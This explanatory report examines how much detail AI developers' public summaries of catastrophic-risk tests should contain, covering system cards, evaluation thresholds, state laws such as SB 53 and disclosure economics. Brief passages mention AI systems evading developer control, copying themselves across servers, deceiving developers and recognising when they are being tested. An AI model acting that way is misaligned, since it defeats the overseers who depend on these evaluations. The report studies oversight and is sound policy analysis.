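# How much detail public summaries of AI catastrophic-risk assessments need

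## What is a public summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment?

A public summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment is an AI developer's published account of its efforts to find out whether a new model could help cause mass harm. Before release, the developer's staff, sometimes with outside experts, test the model for abilities that would help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, and for signs that the model might escape human control. Their data and reasoning make up the full assessment, which stays inside the company. The public gets a shorter account, usually as part of a system card, the document a developer publishes about a released model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some developers call this document a model card, and some researchers call it a model report. The public summary can also be as short as a sentence in a launch announcement.

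### From model card to system card

The system card grew out of the model card, a shorter document with a different purpose. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to each trained model they release. The concern at the time was biased software. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and buyers had no way of knowing this in advance. The proposed card had nine sections, from intended use to caveats, and focused on test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments, and the proposal did not cover weapons. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and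 did not ask them to reveal proprietary techniques.

By 2024, model cards were common enough for *What's documented in AI?* (2024) to analyse some 32,000 of them. Public reporting on catastrophic risk developed separately, from the safety frameworks that AI companies began to publish in September 2023. These are policies that set out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does when they appear. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, and the system card became the usual place to report the test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model that the company released in September 2026, is more than 200 pages long.

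Readers' ability to check these documents has changed more than the documents' length. A buyer who doubted the model card for a smile detector could test the detector on some photographs. Hardly anyone outside the company can repeat an assessment of whether a model would help build a weapon, so readers have to rely on what the developer publishes.

### Harms and thresholds

Developers usually assess three kinds of harm: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot correct or stop it. Loss of control is the least settled category. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, compared the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, in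 which models speed up AI development by doing the work of expert researchers. Only some of the companies also check whether a model could copy itself across servers or deceive its developers. Anthropic has one category for AI systems that act against human intentions in high-stakes settings and another for automated research. OpenAI tracks "AI self-improvement" in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and covers loss of control in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. A reader who compares two companies on "loss of control" may therefore be comparing different things.

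For each kind of harm, the developer sets a threshold, the level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

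None of these thresholds includes a number, so much depends on how "meaningful" and "significantly" are interpreted. Microsoft argues that thresholds in words allow flexibility while the science is young. METR reports that xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Magic (which builds coding models) rely much more on quantitative benchmarks. Outsiders also have little say in where companies set their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that an internal group at OpenAI approves the threat models, which describe who might do what harm and how, and that no third party validates them.

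### How developers test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Evaluators cannot stage the real event, so they test parts of it. They may ask the model a fixed set of questions, have specialists work with it on a harmful plan and rate the result, or compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. Anthropic used several such methods for Mythos 5.1, including long virology tasks, questions about laboratory images, and panels of biology and chemistry experts.

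The score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, explains that the same model can perform very differently on the same task under different elicitation. Safeguards also affect the score, because a model that refuses to answer gets no marks, even if it could have answered correctly. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusal training. Anthropic took several of its Mythos 5.1 scores from such a version because refusals were lowering the results.

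The score also needs a baseline for comparison, such as the score of human experts. Without the experts' average of 0.221, Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 out of 1 on the laboratory-image questions would look like a mediocre exam result.

Evaluators often hope to rule out an ability, which means showing that the model lacks it. This is a stronger claim than saying that they didn't find it. A model that does badly on a very easy test of a skill probably lacks that skill, but a bad result on a hard test, or after little effort to elicit the skill, is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, which is a weaker claim than saying that Astra had reached it.

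### One test, from transcripts to launch post

A hypothetical example shows what happens to a test result before it reaches the public. Suppose a developer writes 100 questions about failed virology experiments and asks its model to explain each failure, with ten attempts per question.

The testers now have 1,000 transcripts. A virologist who read them could tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and would notice that the model refused to answer in 80 of them.

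Next, graders mark each attempt right or wrong, and 460 are right. The testers now have a table with a score out of ten for every question. It omits the reasoning and doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. A reader can still see that the model did better on the 20 questions about the skill that worries biosecurity experts most, with 160 of 200 attempts right, than on the other 80, with 300 of 800.

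The model's average score is 46%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model is middling at everything or, as is the case here, scores 80% on the questions that matter most and 37.5% on the rest. It also doesn't show that the model answered 71 of the 100 questions correctly at least once, which would matter to a patient attacker who could check the answers. Readers also need the size of the test to judge how precise the average is. With 100 questions, it is uncertain by about seven points in each direction.

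Before the test, the developer decided that a score under 50%, the average of twelve virologists on the same questions, would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. The model scored 46%, so the result becomes "below the cut-off". That phrase leaves out the four-point gap and the fact that the gap is smaller than the uncertainty. The score also depends on 80 refusals, which were counted as wrong. Of the 920 answers the model gave, 460 were right, which is exactly 50%. Had it done equally well on the 80 it refused, it would have reached the cut-off, and the developer could not have ruled out that level of skill.

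A second, less obvious loss occurs at this stage. The cut-off is a score on one test, while the safety framework describes its threshold in words, as helping novices or replacing specialists. Someone judged that a score of 50% on these questions could represent that threshold. A reader who learns only that the model came in "below" does not learn that anyone made this judgement, or why.

A committee then weighs this test with several others and decides that the model has not reached the threshold and can be released with its ordinary safeguards. The decision does not show which test counted most or whether any member objected.

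For the system card, an employee writes a paragraph: "We tested the model's ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. It performed below expert level. Together with our other evaluations, this indicates that the model does not reach our threshold for biological risk." Testers have to reduce transcripts to scores and scores to a decision to reach a conclusion, but the detail missing from this paragraph could have been kept. Its writer has all the earlier material and could add the 46%, the twelve virologists and the 80 refusals in three more sentences. McCaslin and colleagues drafted model answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of its items.

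The launch post has room for one sentence: "Our testing found no significant increase in biological risk." This sentence omits the particular test and the threshold. It also replaces "does not reach our threshold" with a stronger claim, "no significant increase". "Found no" is ambiguous too, since it could mean that the developer ruled the ability out or only that it did not come across it.

Real releases follow a similar course, if less crudely. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which it treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, but with somewhat reduced confidence, because the helpful-only version that the experts used may have been weaker in some respects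 than the released one. The launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, covers the assessment in one paragraph, which lists the kinds of test and concludes that the model "still falls short of the next risk tier". It gives no scores and doesn't mention the reduced confidence. The post links to the full card, but someone who reads only the post can't tell whether the model fell well short of the tier or came close to it. This does vary between models. Three months earlier, in the card for the preceding model, Anthropic had called the same judgement "much less clear" than for the models before it.

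Some developers publish summaries at different levels of detail in separate documents. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes its fuller public summaries as safety reports and summarises those reports in its model cards.

### Four things a developer can report

What gets lost along the way can be sorted by asking what a developer has actually told its readers. There are four possibilities, here with the invented test as the example:

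1. That it did an assessment. "We tested the model for biological risk before release."
2. What it concluded. "The model does not reach our threshold."
3. What it measured. "The model scored 46% on 100 questions, and twelve virologists averaged 50%."
4. How it measured. "The model had ten attempts at each question and no tools, we counted refusals as wrong answers, and we fixed the cut-off beforehand."

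Developers don't always work down the list in order. The Mythos 5.1 launch post includes something from the first, the second and the fourth (the kinds of test), but nothing from the third. A developer can also publish a page of scores and say almost nothing about how it got them.

To let a reader check the developer's judgement, a public summary must go far enough down this list to include evidence that could give the reader a reason to disagree. Publishing the whole record would do this, but some of the transcripts would be hazardous in themselves, and companies have trade secrets to protect. Full reporting also does not make a test good. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that a developer could meet their standard with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it gave outsiders enough information to spot the flaws. In the invented case, a reader who has only the first two items can decide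 whether to trust the developer but has no evidence for disputing its conclusion. The third item would show that the decision was close, but the reader would need the fourth to find the 80 refusals that may have determined it.

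## How much detail does the law require?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The requirement comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same wording, and a European code of practice contains a similar commitment. None of these texts specifies how much detail a summary must contain. A developer could probably comply with the California law by publishing three sentences that state a conclusion and give no measurements.

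### What SB 53 requires

The Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of the Act that deals with publication, requires every frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. For a developer below the revenue line, this report can be a short list of product facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Only a large developer must add summaries of the following:

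- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

New York's law, which borrows the California wording, requires risk summaries only from large developers, as Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) wrongly list the summaries as a duty of "the frontier developer" in general. A start-up that used investors' money to train a very large model before it had much revenue could therefore leave catastrophic risk out of its transparency report altogether.

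The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers much the same harms as the developers' own frameworks. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text as reproduced in the AI-law database AGORA, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

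A large developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes under its own framework. If the framework has no test for whether a model can copy itself across servers, the developer has nothing to summarise on that subject. But the framework can also raise the minimum level of detail, because the Act penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A developer that has promised in its framework to publish its evaluation scores, for example, has to publish them.

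A developer may publish the summaries inside a larger document, such as a system card. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

The Act does not define "summary" or "results", and the meaning of "results" matters more. In ordinary speech, the word covers both "the model scored 46% and the experts averaged 50%" and "the model did not reach our threshold". There is a decent case that the Act requires the scores. The legislators found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, and they called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". They also instructed courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. A lawyer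 could argue that a verdict from the developer's own committee, published without the scores, is not objective reporting.

The case against seems stronger. Elsewhere, the same section requires the framework to describe how the developer applies safeguards "based on the results of assessments", and a verdict that the model has reached a threshold is usually what triggers stronger safeguards. The legislative history supports the same conclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing shortly before the final votes, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It also states that, to reduce opposition, the bill's sponsors had dropped independent audits, simplified the disclosure requirements, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million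 to $1 million.

California's legislators can specify what a summary must cover when they want to. AB 2013, their 2024 law on training data, also requires a "high-level summary", but it lists twelve things the summary must include.

### The shortest summary that would comply

Here is an attempt at a minimal summary for an imaginary large developer:

> We assessed this model under our frontier AI framework for catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. No third-party evaluators took part. The model did not reach any of the framework's thresholds. We applied the safeguards that the framework requires for such models, and our safety committee approved the release.

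These 55 words touch on all four required subjects. They fall far short of best practice, which the Act encourages but does not require. The developer would still have to publish the product facts somewhere, and could put them and the summary in a system card about something else. If the statements are true, the summary might violate only the ban on misleading statements.

Suppose the developer ran the invented virology test from the previous section, in which the model fell just short of the cut-off and the testers counted 80 refusals as wrong answers. The statement "It did not reach any of the framework's thresholds" would accurately report the committee's decision. But it would arguably be misleading, since few readers would guess that the refusals may have kept the model below the cut-off. To win a case, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the omission made the statement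 materially misleading, and also overcome the good-faith exception. The exception might protect a company that had honestly overlooked the effect of the refusals, but it would be much harder to claim if a tester had pointed out the effect in writing and the committee had ignored her.

A court could decide this only from the company's internal record, which readers of the summary never see, so an employee would be the person most likely to report a problem. The Act protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. But according to the committee's analysis, the bill's sponsors removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so a virologist hired on contract for the test might not be covered.

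The ban on misleading statements also gives a cautious developer a reason to write less, because a claim such as "We corrected for refusals" could turn out to be false. Leaving refusals out of the summary avoids that risk. The Act's rule on redactions has a similar gap. A developer who blacks out a score in a published document must describe and justify the redaction, but the rule doesn't cover scores that were never included.

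The penalty is not large either. It is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue above which a developer counts as large, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

Official guidance could fill in the missing detail, but the Act doesn't require any agency to write it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 2027. This duty doesn't require the department to consider what a summary is.

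Many developers, such as Anthropic in its card for Mythos 5.1, publish far more than 55 words. They have reasons beyond the law to do so, including their customers, their critics and their own commitments. But a developer that stopped caring about them could cut its public summary to almost nothing and still have a good argument that it was obeying the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, then compromised with the bill's sponsor. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier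 AI Models* (2026).

In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the list of summaries matches California's almost word for word. The two laws differ slightly, though Morrison Foerster calls their frameworks and transparency reports identical. New York's section on transparency has no clause encouraging best practice. New York also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description. The words "in detail" apply to the developer's general plans and don't appear in the paragraph on assessments of particular models, so the 55-word summary would satisfy New York's law about as well as California's.

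In New York, the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The state's enforcement rules also leave more room for change, because the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. MultiState reports that the department may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so state officials might be able to specify what a summary must contain without new legislation.

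Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing to 6 July 2026 and describes the Act as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The Act takes effect on the same day as New York's law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it requires summaries from large developers, lets developers publish them in a system card, and encourages but does not require best practice.

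The engrossed (pre-signing) version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* went further than California's law by requiring developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help researchers compare scores across many releases, if developers published them. But the requirement presumably would not ensure more detail, since the 55-word summary would also be machine-readable if saved as a text file.

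The engrossed text's more substantial addition is a yearly audit. From 2028, each large developer would hire an auditor every year with whom it shares no financial interest. The auditor would see unredacted material and report on whether the developer had substantially complied with the section, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the report. An auditor deciding whether 55 words were enough would face the same undefined word as a Californian court. But the section also bans misleading statements, so an auditor could compare "did not reach any of the framework's thresholds" with the test records and find the 80 refusals. The audit might therefore make a short summary more trustworthy without making it longer.

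### The European code

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way of meeting them. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the chapter's drafting say they assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs the chapter must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report on each model it places on the market.

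Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories publish a "summarised version" of the Model Report, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. This version must include "high-level descriptions" of the results of the risk assessment and of the safeguards. Under the Code's glossary, "including", in all its grammatical forms, introduces a minimum, so these descriptions are the least that the summary must contain, but the glossary doesn't define "high-level".

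Two exceptions, neither of which is in SB 53, weaken the commitment. Signatories have to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a reluctant company could argue that publication isn't necessary. They are also exempt if the model meets the Code's criteria for being "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

For a model that does fall under the commitment, the 55-word summary would be harder to defend under the Code than under California law. "We applied the safeguards that the framework requires" mentions safeguards without describing any of them. The Code also requires the summary to be of a report that must contain evaluation results, elicitation methods and comparisons with human baselines. A critic could reasonably say that a text that mentions none of these does not summarise the report. The critic could also cite the Code's instruction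 to interpret its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The company would reply that the drafters required test results and elicitation methods for the AI Office but chose "high-level descriptions" for the public.

### How developers have filled in a template

Regulators could avoid these arguments by issuing a form with fixed fields. The EU has issued such a form for a different disclosure, the summary of training data that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

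The researchers found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. They also identified 20 models that they thought should have had a summary but didn't. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Their main complaint was that the information in the summaries was generally not detailed enough for anyone to act on.

Many of the gaps were in answers to direct questions. The template has a field for the internet domains the developer collected data from, but no provider named specific websites. It also has a field for the names of crawlers (programs that collect web pages), but some companies, including Mistral, left those out. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't specify the version, although its contents differ between versions. Other answers were too vague to check. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures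 to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it used them on the model in question.

The template also did not make clear which models needed their own summary. Google published one document for a whole model family, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often revealed important differences between related models. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same problem could arise under SB 53, which requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough.

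The template made missing answers easy to identify, although it did not guarantee that providers would answer. Because it had a field for the websites, the researchers could state that no provider had named them, and they could check 38 documents from many companies against the same questions. Nobody could review SB 53 summaries in this way. If a developer doesn't mention how many attempts its model had at each question, a critic can call the summary uninformative but can't point to an empty field. The critic would have to show that the summary was misleading, which is much harder.

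The largest weakness of the comparison, though, is that developers' motives may differ. A company that lists the websites it copied may give evidence to people who want to sue it. The AI Accountability Lab points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of user comments, and that Anthropic's summary has no information about scraped domains. Developers have less to fear from publishing a virology score, and several have done so voluntarily. They might fill in a template for risk assessments more willingly than the one for training data, but they might be just as evasive about a score close to a threshold.

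The researchers also describe their analysis as preliminary. They assigned the grades themselves, and enforcement had hardly begun when they published. They didn't grade a comparable set of summaries written without a template, so the review can't show whether or how much the template improved the answers.

The subject matter also differs. Whether a company crawled a website is a question of fact, and a template for risk assessments could have similar factual fields for the score, the number of attempts and how refusals were treated. A field for the judgement that links a test score to a threshold written in words would be harder to design, because a developer could fill it with a sentence as vague as "may use".

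## When does a stated conclusion tell a reader anything?

Suppose a developer publishes only its conclusion that the model did not reach the threshold. That statement is good evidence, even without any scores, if the developer would almost certainly have written something else about a dangerous model. Readers learn nothing about the danger if it would have written the same sentence either way.

### An invented example

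Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a stated conclusion should change a reader's estimate of risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. She expects the developer to announce "threshold not reached" 95% of the time if the ability is absent and 80% of the time if it is present. Out of 1,000 such models, the developer would make this announcement for 160 of the 200 with the ability and 760 of the 800 without it, or 920 in total. The announcement should therefore lower her estimate only slightly, from 20% to 160/920, or about 17%.

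Now suppose the developer publishes a result, such as a score far below the experts' average, and describes the test well enough for her to judge it. She thinks such a result would appear 90% of the time if the ability were absent and 10% if it were present. She would then expect it from 720 of the 800 harmless models and 20 of the 200 dangerous ones, so her estimate that the model is dangerous falls to 20/740, or about 3%.

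The difference comes from the ratio between each pair of percentages. The announcement is only 1.2 times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, while the published result is nine times as likely. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth. A developer that announced "threshold not reached" for every model would send a neutral signal, even if it believed every announcement.

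The figure of 80% does not require anyone to lie. The testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or the threshold may be worded loosely enough for a committee to decide that a worrying score falls short of it. In the invented virology test, the error came from counting 80 refusals as wrong answers.

A reader who trusts the developer more needs less evidence. If she thought the developer would clear only 10% of dangerous models, the announcement alone would lower her estimate of the chance that this model is dangerous to about 3%. Two readers can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same announcement, and they can't use it to settle their disagreement about the developer. Published results could settle it, but only if a dangerous model would have produced different results.

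Unwelcome announcements are more informative. On the original figures, the developer would announce something other than "threshold not reached" for 40 of the dangerous models and 40 of the harmless ones, so a reader who saw such an announcement should raise their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 50%.

### What readers should make of silence

When a developer states a conclusion without the scores, readers can in theory learn a lot from its choice to omit them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples who may keep quiet about the contents but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six. Since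 buyers always assume the worst that his statement allows, the seller does best to give the true number. Economists call this process unravelling.

By the same reasoning, readers should take "below the threshold" to mean "only just below the threshold", because a developer with a comfortable margin could have reported it. In the invented virology test, this reading would have been nearly right, since the model scored 46% against a cut-off of 50%.

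Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data, then considered a buyer who can take in only a few of them. He describes an equilibrium (neither side would gain by changing its behaviour) in which the salesman reports the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. If a launch post has room for only two test results, a reader could reasonably assume that the omitted results are no better than the worse of the two.

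Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, there is no reason to require it by law. If his conditions held for AI, the summaries that SB 53 requires would be largely redundant, because developers with good results would already have published them and readers would already suspect developers that hadn't. But he advised treating this conclusion with "extreme caution", and several of his conditions look doubtful for AI.

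One of them is that readers know what the sender knows. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm their firms' future earnings. Smith explains the answer in a set of Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Investors who hear nothing can't tell these managers from the ones with bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without giving it away.

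In an invented example, test results are spread evenly from 0, the most alarming, to 100, the most reassuring, and each developer wants readers to think its result is as high as possible. If every developer has run the test and readers know it, unravelling is complete. If half of them have not run it, developers with results below about 41 stay silent. A rational reader then treats silence as a result of about 41, although the silent developers that did run the test average about 21. If one in ten has not run it, the cut-off for silence falls to about 24.

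If a report omits a subject altogether, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer withheld results or never ran the tests. But if a developer announces that its model did not reach a threshold, the announcement implies that an assessment took place, so a lack of results cannot explain the missing scores.

Developers might instead leave out results because publishing them would do the developer some harm. Smith also describes models from the early 1980s in which disclosure is expensive, so only firms with sufficiently good news disclose. On the scale above, if publishing harms a developer as much as losing ten points of readers' esteem, those with results below 20 stay silent. A virology score costs little to print, but details of the test might help an attacker or a competitor, and every added claim creates some legal risk. A reader who sees no score can't tell which of these reasons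 applied, or whether the score was embarrassing.

Grossman also assumed that buyers could check the seller's claims. Anyone with scales can confirm the weight of a diamond, he noted, but nobody can check a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" because "best" is too vague. The claim that a model "does not provide meaningful uplift to novices" is closer to the doctor's. Grossman's seller also loses money when buyers suspect the worst, whereas a company that buys a coding assistant may not pay any less for it because of concerns about its virology capabilities.

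Finally, the theory holds only if readers are sceptical, and real readers may be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

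A receiver in a laboratory game can learn the truth after each round and play again, but readers of system cards get very little feedback of that kind. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model can't help to make a weapon, readers may never find out, or may find out because someone has used the model to make one. This is an inference from a laboratory game to a very different audience, though, and specialists who read every system card may be harder to fool.

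### Strong scores, reassuring conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, a specialist who tracks AI companies' safety work, examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in June 2025. His main complaint was that the models' results often looked strong, yet the companies concluded that the models were not too dangerous and usually did not explain why.

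Stein-Perlman's first example was o3, a model that OpenAI had released that spring. OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them over its "High" threshold. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described o3's performance on one test as reaching saturation, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. On the other three, according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI's results matched or substantially exceeded those of human experts. OpenAI did not explain why it still thought that o3 lacked the ability, or what results would have changed its mind.

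A model that can help novices is surely at least as likely to get scores like these as one that can't, so a reader who had only the four results should have become more worried. Any reassurance had to come from something else, which OpenAI may have had. Its threshold concerns practical help to novices, and a model could beat virologists on written questions yet fail to get an amateur through the laboratory work. But if that was OpenAI's reasoning, it needed to say so and give some evidence.

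Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help users past the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was less capable than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was more capable.

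Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The company gave cut-offs for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had led to its conclusions. For an earlier model, it had written that one biology test was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out such abilities. In the Claude 4 report, it dropped this warning and stated only that the models were below the cut-off. A reader who saw only the newer report would have found that result reassuring.

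OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not state what percentage would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind had not published its cut-offs either, but Stein-Perlman accepted that its models' cyber scores were low enough to suggest that they lacked the ability.

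The other problem is that a dangerous model might also have produced low scores. Meta once ran cyber tests with very little elicitation and took the low scores as reassurance. Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman believes Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, but the 5% score was almost no evidence for that conclusion. When Google DeepMind recalculated a score on AI research tasks to allow for several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked such examples for effect, because outsiders lack the information for a systematic comparison.

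The missing step can reverse a conclusion. After OpenAI released GPT-4, it tested whether access to the model helped students and experts with five parts of planning a biological attack, and reported no statistically significant effect. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan objected that OpenAI had treated the five parts as unrelated experiments, and so required much stronger evidence from each. The experts had done better with GPT-4 on all five parts. Chan thinks OpenAI should have combined the parts as a single task, which would have made the improvement significant. Statisticians can argue about which method was right only because OpenAI published more than "no significant effect". Chan generally advises readers to distrust companies' headline claims and look at their specific ones, which he finds are almost always correct.

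Commenters disputed parts of Stein-Perlman's review. On LessWrong, one defended Anthropic's very high cut-offs, arguing that existing tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so even an excellent score is weak evidence that a model would be useful in a real project. The commenter agreed, though, that Anthropic's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another pointed out that outsiders can partly check the companies' claims by testing the released models. This probably works better for coding than for biology, where a released model may refuse to answer and outsiders have no helpful-only version.

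When someone on LessWrong asked why any of this mattered, Stein-Perlman replied that he didn't know. He didn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much, and he doubted that governments used them much either.

Some later reports, such as Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, include more of the reasoning. Companies also began to base their safety claims on safeguards, as Stein-Perlman noted in an August 2025 follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A developer that relies on its safeguards no longer has to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities, but readers then need evidence that the safeguards work. Complaints about overconfidence have continued. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that assessments of whether models have harmful aims of their own are less reliable than system cards suggest, partly because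 models may recognise that they are being tested.

### Can a conclusion be enough?

There is a reasonable case for publishing only conclusions. In the invented example, the reader learned little from the conclusion because she thought the developer would clear 80% of dangerous models. If something else could lower her estimate to about 10%, she would learn as much from the conclusion as she did from the published result.

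A developer's reputation might give readers a reason to believe its stated conclusions. Managers disclose bad news more often than the simple models predict, and Smith suggests that some do so to become known as forthcoming. AI developers can earn the same reputation. Anthropic has admitted that Opus 4 might be dangerous, and OpenAI has admitted that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber ability in Astra. These admissions are evidence that the companies do not clear every model, so their reassuring conclusions deserve somewhat more belief. But a reputation for accuracy depends on people noticing mistakes, and a wrong conclusion about a weapon that nobody has tried to build is very hard to notice.

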